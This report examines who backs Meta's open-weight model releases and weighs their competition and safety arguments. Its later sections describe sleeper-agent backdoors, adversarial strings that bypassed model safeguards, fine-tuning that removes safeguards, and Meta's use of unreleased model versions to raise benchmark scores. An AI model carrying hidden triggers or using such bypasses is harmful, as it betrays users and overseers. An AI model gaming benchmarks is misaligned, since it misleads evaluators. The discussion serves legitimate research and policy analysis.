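# Supporters of Mark Zuckerberg's open-weights strategy: who they are and what they argue

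## What Meta released and who supported it

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds large AI models and since 2023 has published many of them for anyone to download and run. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends the practice as good for both society and Meta. Venture capitalists, software founders, university researchers and a few government officials have backed him, some by praising particular Meta models and others by arguing for published models in general. Meta has changed its practice more than once. In October 2026 it published a strong model but withheld a stronger one, so support for what it did in 2023 does not imply support for its current practice.

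### Open weights and open source

Meta publishes model weights, the numbers (often many billions) that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to a prompt. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further for a new purpose. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. A closed model stays on its maker's servers, and users reach it through an app or a paid interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their frontier models, the most capable of the day, this way.

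Zuckerberg usually calls Meta's models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative (OSI) says they are not. The OSI is a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. In July 2023 its director, Stefano Maffulli, objected to the licence of Meta's newly published Llama 2 model. The OSI's definition forbids licences from discriminating against persons or groups, yet Meta required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The definition also forbids licences from ruling out fields of use, and Meta had attached a list of banned purposes.

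In October 2024 the OSI published a definition of open-source AI, which added a further test. A developer must also release the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta has not done this for Llama. It replied that no single definition of open-source AI exists and that the older ones do not fit modern models. That reply has some merit on data, since hardly anyone could afford to retrain a frontier model even with the data. But it does not address the licence, whose restrictions would stop even conventional software from qualifying as open source.

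### From LLaMA to Muse

Meta announced the first LLaMA models in February 2023, and *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) dates the company's open-weight line from then. The models came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters (roughly, another word for weights). Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed to non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted them on the forum 4chan without Meta's consent, making them available to anyone.

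Meta deliberately published the weights of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and allowed most companies to use them commercially. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has described a long internal debate before the release, which Zuckerberg settled in favour of publishing the weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 a year later, on 23 July 2024. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Meta ranked it alongside the best closed models.

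Zuckerberg published the essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on the same day. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced the closed versions of Unix. He argued that developers want to adapt models to their own data, keep that data private, pay less, and avoid dependence on a supplier who can change the terms. He said Meta had its own interest in open models because Apple's control of the iPhone had constrained its products, and he did not want another company to have the same control over it in AI. He wrote that publishing weights would cost Meta little because selling access to models was not its business. He also argued that outside scrutiny would make open models safer, and that wide access would stop any one actor from gaining too much power.

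Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and, according to Fortune (2026), later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise its benchmark scores. Zuckerberg's tone had changed by July 2025, when he wrote an essay on "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human ability and serves individuals. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Muse Spark, the first model from his rebuilt laboratory, was closed when Meta released it in April 2026. Few people could use it outside Meta's own products, according to Fortune.

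Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. Nolan reports that Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. Users may download and alter Glimmer but do not get everything used to make it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

Zuckerberg published a second long essay with it, *The Future is for Everyone*. In it he argues for a philosophy in which individual empowerment brings prosperity, superintelligence is used mainly for invention, and a balance of power keeps people safe. He also opposes restrictions on foreign open models, most of which are Chinese, and asks Washington to remove the hurdles facing American developers of open models. Nolan suspects more immediate motives as well, because Meta's recent models had fallen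 short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a commitment to openness gave the company a way to stand out and a political argument for support.

Zuckerberg also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the "coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). On 2 September, Meta released a newer closed model, Muse Spark 1.3, and would not tell Constantin whether it would ever open the weights (*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Meta released the promised model as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, two months after his promise. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Using only a small share of the parameters at a time reduces computation, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. Meta ran it on two linked Apple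 desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them.

Test results support the claim in Meta's title. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reproduces company figures in which Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, compared with 31.1 for the American open-weight model Inkling. On a coding test it scored 76.4, behind three Chinese open models, the best of which scored 85. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), by an independent analyst, also places it well ahead of other American open models and behind the leading Chinese ones.

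Days earlier, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, whose weights remain closed. Lambert ranks it level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology.

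That explanation does not obviously cover the next release, Muse Ember (9 November 2026), which is also closed and is the smallest Muse model that Meta sells. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026) scores it at 36 on a general capability index, compared with 37 for Muse Spark 1.3. It is hard to see a security reason for withholding a model of that strength less than a month after publishing Muse Spark Open. Meta does have a clear commercial reason, since it charges for every use of Ember.

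### The terms of Muse Spark Open

Meta published its two open Muse models under different licences. Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard OSI-approved software licence, so the remaining objection to calling it open source is the missing training data. Meta wrote its own Muse Model License for Muse Spark Open. In its announcement, Meta mentions only "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free".

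Accounts of those terms differ on the most important number, the revenue threshold. According to Riley, a company that charges customers for hosted access to the model needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue over twelve months exceeds $20 million. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month across the company's whole business, which is twelve times as high. A hosting start-up with revenue of $50 million a year would have to negotiate with Meta on Riley's reading but not on Lambert's. Both describe a charge on resale, and Lambert notes that other makers of open-weight models use similar clauses to claim a share of what hosts earn. Riley says a developer who builds the model into an application owes nothing.

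Other conditions apply regardless of how much a company earns. Products must carry a "Built with" label, and users may not use the model for military purposes or to run critical infrastructure. Lambert says the acceptable-use policy alone means the model is not open source in the software sense, the same complaint the OSI made in 2023. He adds that the terms also cover the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether a developer may safely train another model on them. He expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

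The label has legal weight in the European Union. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, makers of truly open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Kitson presents Muse Spark Open as a way to use that exemption, but this looks doubtful. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require separate commercial permission for particular uses, and Meta's licence requires this on either account of the $20 million clause. Glimmer has a much better claim to the exemption.

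### The supporters

The nearest thing to a list of supporters is a three-sentence statement that Meta published with Llama 2 in July 2023, signed by just under a hundred people. They endorsed "an open innovation approach to AI", which they credited with bringing "visibility, scrutiny and trust", and concluded that "Opening today's Llama models will let everyone benefit from this technology." They did not mention competition, which later became the investors' most prominent argument. They also referred only to "today's" models, and Llama 2 was well short of the frontier even in 2023, so they did not commit themselves to supporting the release of whatever Meta might build three years later.

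Marc Andreessen, Martin Casado and five of their colleagues signed as partners of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley investment firm. Andreessen has been a director of Meta since 2008, and shareholders re-elected him in May 2025. His seat may matter more now because, according to Axios, Zuckerberg has said that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models. Two more signatories, Drew Houston of Dropbox and Tony Xu of DoorDash, were also Meta directors at the time. The list includes all three men's outside jobs but not their Meta board seats.

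Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in companies that gain from open weights. It led a large investment in the French developer Mistral in December 2023, and it is an early backer of Databricks, which helps businesses adapt models to their own data. But the firm has also owned shares in OpenAI, so it does not depend entirely on the success of open models.

Hugging Face co-founder Julien Chaumond signed the statement, but his co-founder Clem Delangue did not. Hugging Face runs the website where most developers download open weights, including Meta's, and it earns money from paid accounts, computing and services for companies. Delangue argues for open AI in general, and his business would do about as well if the best open models came from a company other than Meta. Investors in Hugging Face are also on Meta's list, including the heads of Lux Capital and Betaworks. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm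 and IBM invested in Hugging Face a month after the statement, and an employee of each had signed it.

LeCun was a Meta employee and did not sign either. He founded the company's AI research laboratory in 2013 and argued for open release, inside Meta and in public, until he left in late 2025 to start his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. Wang signed in 2023 as head of Scale AI, a supplier of training data. Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025 and hired him.

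The academics on the list come from Berkeley, Harvard and the École normale supérieure, and also from Kinshasa, Pretoria and Jodhpur, where researchers had little chance of training such a model themselves. All of them can use free weights for research. A few had closer ties. Sham Kakade, for example, co-directs Harvard's Kempner Institute, which Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, founded with a gift of $500 million. The most senior official is Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI of the United Arab Emirates, which was publishing its own open-weight models, called Falcon, in the same year.

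| Supporter | Position | What they endorsed | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | Meta's Llama models (2023 statement); open-source AI in general | Meta director since 2008, re-elected in 2025; his firm's AI investments |
| Martin Casado | General partner, Andreessen Horowitz | The same | The firm's investments, in open and closed developers |
| Clem Delangue | Chief executive, Hugging Face | Open weights and open source in general | His company's income depends on a supply of downloadable models |
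| Yann LeCun | Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025; now founder of a start-up | Meta's releases and open AI in general | Employment at Meta for twelve years; now his own company |
| Academic signatories | Professors and laboratory heads | Meta's Llama models, as of 2023 | Free research material; for a few, funding from Zuckerberg or Meta |
| Official signatories | Mainly Omar Al Olama, UAE minister for AI | Meta's Llama models, as of 2023 | A national AI industry less dependent on American suppliers |

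These interests should count against the supporters most when a reader has to take somebody's word. If a Meta director reports that start-ups are thriving on Llama but offers no figures, it is reasonable to discount the report, because he gains if people believe it. The interests matter very little when anyone can check an argument's premises. For example, whether ten firms can host a downloadable model and compete on price does not depend on who owns shares in them. The opponents have interests too, since OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to closed models.

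A stake also doesn't show whether the belief or the money came first. An investor who thinks open models will win will buy into companies that depend on them, and will then seem to be arguing for his portfolio. LeCun has said that he made open research a condition of joining Facebook. The overlaps do make the number of signatures weaker evidence of support, because seven from one investment firm and three from the video-call company Zoom are not ten independent judgements. The list was also never going to include people who had doubts, because Meta assembled it for its own launch.

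Support from someone with nothing to gain is therefore more credible. The digital-rights campaign Fight for the Future (2026) called Zuckerberg's August essay a manifesto of "ridiculous claims and self-serving language" and recalled its efforts to destroy Meta's business model. It still agreed with him about open source, which it considers vital to preventing a future controlled by oligarchs. This shows that people reach the same conclusion without Meta's money or goodwill, though it does not prove the argument sound.

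In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that openness cost Meta little because the company did not sell access to its models. Meta now sells access to Ember, Spark and Wonder, priced per million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), both directly and through Google's and Oracle's clouds. Every competent model it gives away competes with those sales.

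## The argument that open weights increase competition

Investors praise open weights mainly because they put this kind of pressure on companies that sell access to models. Their argument has four premises:

1. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model.
2. If nobody publishes weights, everyone else has to rent access from those few.
3. A model that anyone can download limits the prices and terms that the sellers can set.
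4. Licensing rules would burden open developers most, and would therefore protect the sellers.

### Renting a model or running one

The premise that training is expensive is the easiest to support. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital, which invests in Hugging Face, told a congressional hearing in June 2023 that the most advanced generative models cost more than $100 million to train (transcript in House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Martin Casado told a Senate forum that academics often lack the money and computing power to build large language models and would have no part in the field's progress without open ones (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

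Delangue, who testified alongside Farshchi, said open source lets hundreds of thousands of small companies build with AI and "fosters innovation and fair competition between all". As evidence, he cited the 15,000 organisations using Hugging Face, which had shared more than 200,000 models there. Most of those models were small and specialised, so they are better evidence of a busy market in applications than of a challenge to the frontier developers.

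By July 2026, Hugging Face's CEO had told TechCrunch that companies experiment with a paid interface, then switch to open models as their use and bills grow, according to Recall's *Hugging Face's CEO on why companies are done renting their AI* (2026). Podcast Alpha (2026), in *Why Companies Are Done Renting Their AI*, summarized this as "Own, not rent". Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's co-founder, defended open source as critical to competition the same month. *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discussed what would happen if a handful of frontier laboratories dominated the industry.

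In a hypothetical example with invented prices, a start-up that reviews contracts can pay a closed developer $5 per million tokens, or it can download an open model and run it for $24,000 a month ($16,000 for rented machines and $8,000 for an engineer's time). At first it processes 2 billion tokens a month, so it chooses the closed model, which costs $10,000. Once it processes 10 billion tokens a month, the closed model costs $50,000, while running the open model still costs $24,000 if the same machines can handle the load. The two options cost the same at 4.8 billion tokens a month.

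The start-up doesn't have to run the model itself, though, because any hosting company can download the same weights and sell access to them. If competition among several hosts brings the price down to $1 per million tokens, the start-up pays $10,000 for its 10 billion tokens and needs no machines. Now suppose the closed model is better and saves the start-up $30,000 a month in corrections. That saving is $3 per million tokens, so the start-up will pay at most $4 per million for the closed model, and a developer charging $5 loses the customer.

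How much the closed developer can charge therefore depends on how far behind the open model is. The open model limits the price much more for routine work than for work that only the best models can do.

Some companies have switched from closed to open models. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters moved document review from Anthropic's Claude to a model adapted from Alibaba's open Qwen. Harvey, a legal-software company that used to customise closed models, built its latest model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The shift across the whole market is smaller. Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that the share of AI-buying businesses paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. Anthropic's share in July was 43.5% and OpenAI's was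 39.7%, both slightly up, and Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, saw no drop in spending on either.

Market share is an imperfect test, because an open rival can hold down a seller's price without taking its customers. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, charges $0.15 per million input tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens when it was thought to be the most advanced model on sale. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Kharazian concludes that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. But the other 94% also came from Anthropic, so the cheaper model was often closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete on price even if nobody published weights, and these figures don't show how much open models add to that competition.

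The pressure also lasts only as long as someone pays to train the next open model. DeepSeek, a Chinese open-model developer, lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, and was seeking 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) from investors. Moonshot was asking American cloud companies for up to 30% of what they earn from Kimi K3. To keep $1 per million tokens after paying 30%, a host would have to charge about $1.43. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open gives it a similar claim on large hosts.

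Farshchi worried in 2023 about computing power, because Google and Microsoft were investing in start-ups on condition that they spend the money on the investor's computers. Open weights do not remove this dependence on the big cloud companies. A company that stops renting a model from OpenAI may rent more computers from Microsoft instead, and it is probably using Nvidia's chips either way.

### Regulatory capture

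Andreessen argued in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that large AI companies were encouraging fear of the technology for profit. He wrote that they stood to gain from rules that would create a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open source (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). This is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to their own advantage. He compared it to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they sincerely thought alcohol harmful and bootleggers supported because they made money from the ban. He repeated the comparison on his firm's podcast a month later (Fortune, 2023).

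Casado made the argument to a Senate forum that December. He warned that calls for AI licensing would lead to rules "that incumbent behemoths will exploit" at the expense of start-ups. Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, later wrote that large technology companies had used the same series of forums to ask for licensing that would largely exclude competitors.

Licensing would probably burden open developers most, for two reasons. First, many of them are small, so they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of lawyers and tests. Second, once people have downloaded the weights, even an open developer as rich as Meta can't monitor how they use the model, cut them off, or withdraw it. A licence that required developers to do these things, as closed developers can, would amount to a ban on open weights.

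The premise is weaker for rules that apply only before release and only to the most capable models, because they would not cover a start-up fine-tuning a small model. They would cover Meta, which can afford the required tests.

Andreessen was right that a leading company wanted licences, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023. But that doesn't show whether the rules would be bad. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but their profits didn't make alcohol less harmful. The argument gives legislators a reason to check who wrote a proposal, but they need other evidence to judge the danger.

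### The letter of July 2026

According to TBPN Digest (2025), Andreessen said in August 2025 that he had been "very distressed" a year earlier about whether open-source AI would stay legal in the United States, but now considered that fight effectively won. The fight resumed in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said the model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes reports soon afterwards that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the administration had also considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation.

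Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies responded on 24 July with an open letter. They argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep customers from being locked into one supplier, and create competition among developers of models, chips, cloud services and applications. They asked the government to expand access to computing power, avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and treat distillation as legitimate unless someone uses it unlawfully. They also claimed that openness makes AI more secure. As Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, they did not mention China, even though Chinese models were the ones under threat.

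The list of signatories grew quickly. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, IBM and Mistral. PPC Land counted 77 organisations within days. The later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is still dated 24 July but has more than 250 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, so reports that those three refused to sign are out of date. Anthropic is still absent, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identifies it as the only frontier laboratory to decline.

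Although Anthropic refused to sign the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", but he objected to the letter's claims about security. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He supports proposals that would exempt the less capable models typical of start-ups and universities.

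The best-known opponent of the letter accepts most of its economic argument. The letter also fits poorly with Andreessen's theory, because OpenAI and Google signed it even though they are among the companies best placed to gain from the restrictions on open rivals that it opposes. Forlini doubts that any of the signatories acted purely on principle. She suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer, and that Nvidia expects widely available models to sell more chips. Those motives would explain the signatures, but Andreessen predicted different ones.

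The letter does not endorse Meta. Its signatories include Meta but also many of its competitors, such as Microsoft and Mistral, and they do not praise any Meta model. Someone could agree with the whole letter and still object to Meta's choice of models and the terms on which it releases them. Delangue's opening statement to Congress in 2023 did not endorse Meta either. He did not mention LLaMA, although senators had questioned Zuckerberg about its leak two weeks earlier, according to VentureBeat.

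### What officials have endorsed

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, saw benefits in open-weight models even while it was suing Meta to force it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. In July 2024 its staff wrote that such models could drive innovation, lower costs and give consumers more choice. That month the commission's chair, Lina Khan, told start-up founders that the models could free them from dependence on closed developers and cloud companies. But in 2023 the commission's staff had warned of companies that publish their work to attract users and close it off later.

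The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights in the same month as Khan's speech. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the most capable models and be ready to act. Supporters often cite the finding that restrictions weren't justified as an endorsement, though the NTIA was advising the government to wait and gather evidence.

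The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged open models because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed supplier, and because American ones could become global standards. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) welcomed a plan that put open source "at the center". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, was a vocal supporter of American open models and had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz until the end of 2024, so his support and the firm's should probably not count as independent endorsements.

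Officials of both parties have therefore accepted that open weights can help competition. But a year after the Action Plan, the same administration was considering a ban on the open models that had cut prices most, because they were Chinese. Supporters had usually treated cheap models and American leadership as two benefits of one policy, but the government now had to choose between them.

### Competition between nations

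In September 2023, Yann LeCun argued to the Senate intelligence committee that sharing current tools would support American leadership, because Americans could "develop and improve the foundational models faster than others" could obtain and build on them (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He conceded that adversaries would get the models too. The argument is that a large community of developers at home would improve each model before anyone abroad caught up with the last one.

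He also expected an open model to become an industry standard, "rather than having dozens of companies building many different AI models". This partly conflicts with the market argument, because a shared standard encourages competition among the products built on it but reduces competition among the models themselves. In 2023, the obvious candidate for that standard was his employer's model.

Three years later, the leading open models are Chinese. Chinese labs made the biggest and strongest open model in nearly every month of 2026, according to Hugging Face figures that Nolan reports, and Delangue puts the Chinese share of downloads at 41%. American companies still make the strongest models overall, but they keep those models closed, so their lead is not evidence for LeCun's argument.

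Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, accuses Meta of helping to cause this by giving Llama away. There is evidence that Chinese developers learned from it. The start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi models in 2023, DeepSeek largely followed Llama's design in its first language model, and researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. The accusation is much less convincing for the models that now lead. In 2024 DeepSeek moved to a different design that activates only a small part of the model for each token, and Meta adopted that general approach in Llama 4 after DeepSeek showed how well it worked. Amodei blames the distillation of American models for bringing Chinese laboratories to within a few months of the frontier. If he is right, rivals can learn from a model's answers even when its weights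 are private.

Supporters reply that America fell behind because its companies stopped publishing. In *Ben Horowitz*, its description of a talk Horowitz gave in 2025, a16z blames the Biden administration for keeping American innovation "behind walls" while Chinese developers took over open-source AI. This account is doubtful, because Biden's officials at the NTIA had advised against restrictions, and Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model the week before they gave that advice.

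The reply is more convincing against the companies than against the government. Meta itself closed its best new model in April 2026. *Life After Llama*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, called this "a significant loss for the developer community". If American withdrawal explains the Chinese lead, Meta is partly responsible.

With Muse Spark Open, Meta tried to regain the ground it had lost. Wang told an interviewer at the launch that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should come from America, according to the Chinese news report *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The model trailed several Chinese ones on an overall index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The scores below come from *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026), by the Chinese technology publication 智东西, and, for Kimi K3, from *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (2026), a comparison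 by an engineer, Aleinikov.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 44 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group, China | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, United States | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 39 |

Meta's model does better on cost, at $0.84 per task compared with $2 for its Chinese rivals, according to Aleinikov. That matters to the many businesses that just want a model that is good enough. Lambert, whose publication signed the July letter, estimates that Meta's release and another from the American company Reflection roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He adds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, so Meta may not need the top score to win developers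 back. However, Meta's model was competing with Chinese models that had already been available for two or three months.

Meta could probably have taken the lead outright by publishing the weights of Muse Wonder, its stronger model, but it chose to sell access to it instead.

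## The argument that public scrutiny makes models safer

Supporters of open weights usually argue that publishing a model makes it safer, whereas Wang gave security as one reason for keeping Meta's most advanced models closed. Martin Casado made the supporters' argument most boldly in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, his December 2023 statement to the Senate forum. He called open source "the software world's version of peer review", in which thousands or even millions of people search each line for flaws and the community quickly fixes what they find. In closed systems, he wrote, flaws can stay hidden for a long time.

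Zuckerberg was more careful in his July 2024 essay, which separated unintentional harm from intentional harm. According to TIME, he argued that open models would cause less unintentional harm because more people can examine and improve them. For intentional harm, such as a criminal misusing a model, he argued that governments and large companies could use similar models to keep offenders in check because they have more computing power.

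The whole case for safety through openness needs four things to be true:

1. Outsiders can inspect a published model.
2. Their inspection finds flaws.
3. Fixes reach the people who use the model.
4. Defenders gain more from the model than attackers do.

### What outsiders can inspect

Programmers write source code so that other programmers can read it, and a reviewer can often point to the line that creates a vulnerability. But a model's weights are numbers produced by training, and someone can download all 816 billion parameters of Muse Spark Open and still not know why it answers a question the way it does.

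Casado anticipated this "black box" objection and wrongly told the senators that recent advances had solved the problem. His firm made the same claim to President Biden, in a letter that LeCun also signed, and to the UK Parliament. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. His reply appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that opposes building superintelligence. Casado later conceded the point. Amodei, whose company does much of this research, calls working out how models operate "a task of overriding importance".

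Casado offered a better comparison in *AI Safety Regulations*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host asked about "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a hidden trigger makes them malicious. Casado likened them to backdoors in binaries, the machine-readable files produced from source code. He said that nobody can reliably detect a backdoor in a binary and that "it's the same thing for models".

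He slightly overstated the theory, which only rules out a method that works on every program. Analysts do find backdoors in particular programs. The comparison is still good, but it is hard to reconcile with what he told the Senate. People mostly protect themselves from bad binaries by getting them from sources they trust, such as Apple's App Store. Casado suggested doing the same with models, although peer review is supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

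Researchers who have a model's weights can run it without its maker's filters, measure what happens inside it, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version, none of which they can do through a paid interface. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes earlier studies impossible to reproduce.

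Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, praised Llama 3.1 partly for this reason. He wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that researchers could for the first time study a frontier model "with full access to its internals". He also praised Meta for describing its training and safety tests in great detail.

A model's weights do not reveal the data it was trained on. Andreessen raised this problem himself in August 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Marc Andreessen on AI product strategy, open source risks, Apple's innovator's dilemma* (2025). He said that users can catch a model secretly sending data back to its developer by watching its network traffic, but that without the training data they can't audit the instructions or restrictions the developer has built into its behaviour. He predicted that more developers would publish their data. Meta, where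 he is a director, still withheld the training data for Muse Glimmer a year later.

Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers need the training data to trace a bias to its source, or to check whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. So the first premise is only partly true. Outsiders can examine a published model's behaviour more closely than a closed one's, but they can't read the model as they would read code.

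### Whether anyone finds the flaws

Even in software, publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL encryption library, let attackers read passwords from the memory of web servers. It was in public code for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Openness worked better in March 2024, when the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in the compression tool xz and exposed it before most systems had installed the compromised version.

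Outsiders have also found flaws in models. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used Vicuna, an open model adapted from Meta's LLaMA, to find strings of text that bypassed its safeguards. Many of the same strings worked on ChatGPT and other closed models.

Two years later, outsiders used open weights to check the scores that Meta had obtained with unreleased versions of Llama 4. One of these versions ranked near the top of a popular leaderboard, but the published model ranked far lower when the leaderboard's operators tested it. If Meta had kept the model closed, the operators would have had nothing to compare with the unreleased version.

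Testers can find this kind of flaw by provoking it, but they are much less likely to find a sleeper agent, because they don't know what triggers it.

### Fixing a model after release

Fixing a model usually means training it again and then getting people to use the new version, because a model has no faulty lines to correct as a program does. OpenAI can replace a hosted model for all its users at once, but Meta can only publish a corrected version and hope that people download it. Kapoor and colleagues note that even if download sites stop offering the old version, users can keep their copies and pass them on.

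Fixes can reduce accidents but do little about deliberate misuse, a distinction Zuckerberg draws himself. A hospital whose model gets drug doses wrong will want the corrected version, but a fraudster whose model writes convincing scam letters has no reason to install one that refuses.

Users can also remove most of an open model's safeguards by training it further. The developer can't undo this after release, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) to stop models from learning dangerous material in the first place. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models.

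The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, and the strictest version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless ones in the final stage. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

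The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and about as well as before on other subjects. When the team tried to teach them the missing material, the models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much training in absolute terms, but they expect attackers to struggle to assemble good enough material. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions. Filtering probably works better on facts than on behaviour, since other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes got models that were easier to misuse.

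This is the most constructive answer to the problem that a release can't be reversed, but it means the important safety work happens before the public has seen the model. The same is true of Zuckerberg's plan for Meta's independent board, which according to Axios will also be able to review whether releases meet the safety criteria. The directors would do that review while Meta could still withhold the model, which is no longer possible once public scrutiny begins.

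### What a release adds

Supporters often reply that criminals already have search engines, ordinary software and closed models. The relevant quantity is then marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring it in six steps:

1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
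3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Measure what open models add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In a hypothetical example, criminals break into 100 companies a year using existing tools. The year after someone releases an open model, there are 110 break-ins, and criminals use the model in 60 of them. Reporters would probably blame the model for all 60, but its marginal risk is 10, because the other 50 would have happened anyway. If defenders had used the same model to stop 15 of the 110, the total would have been 95, lower than before the release.

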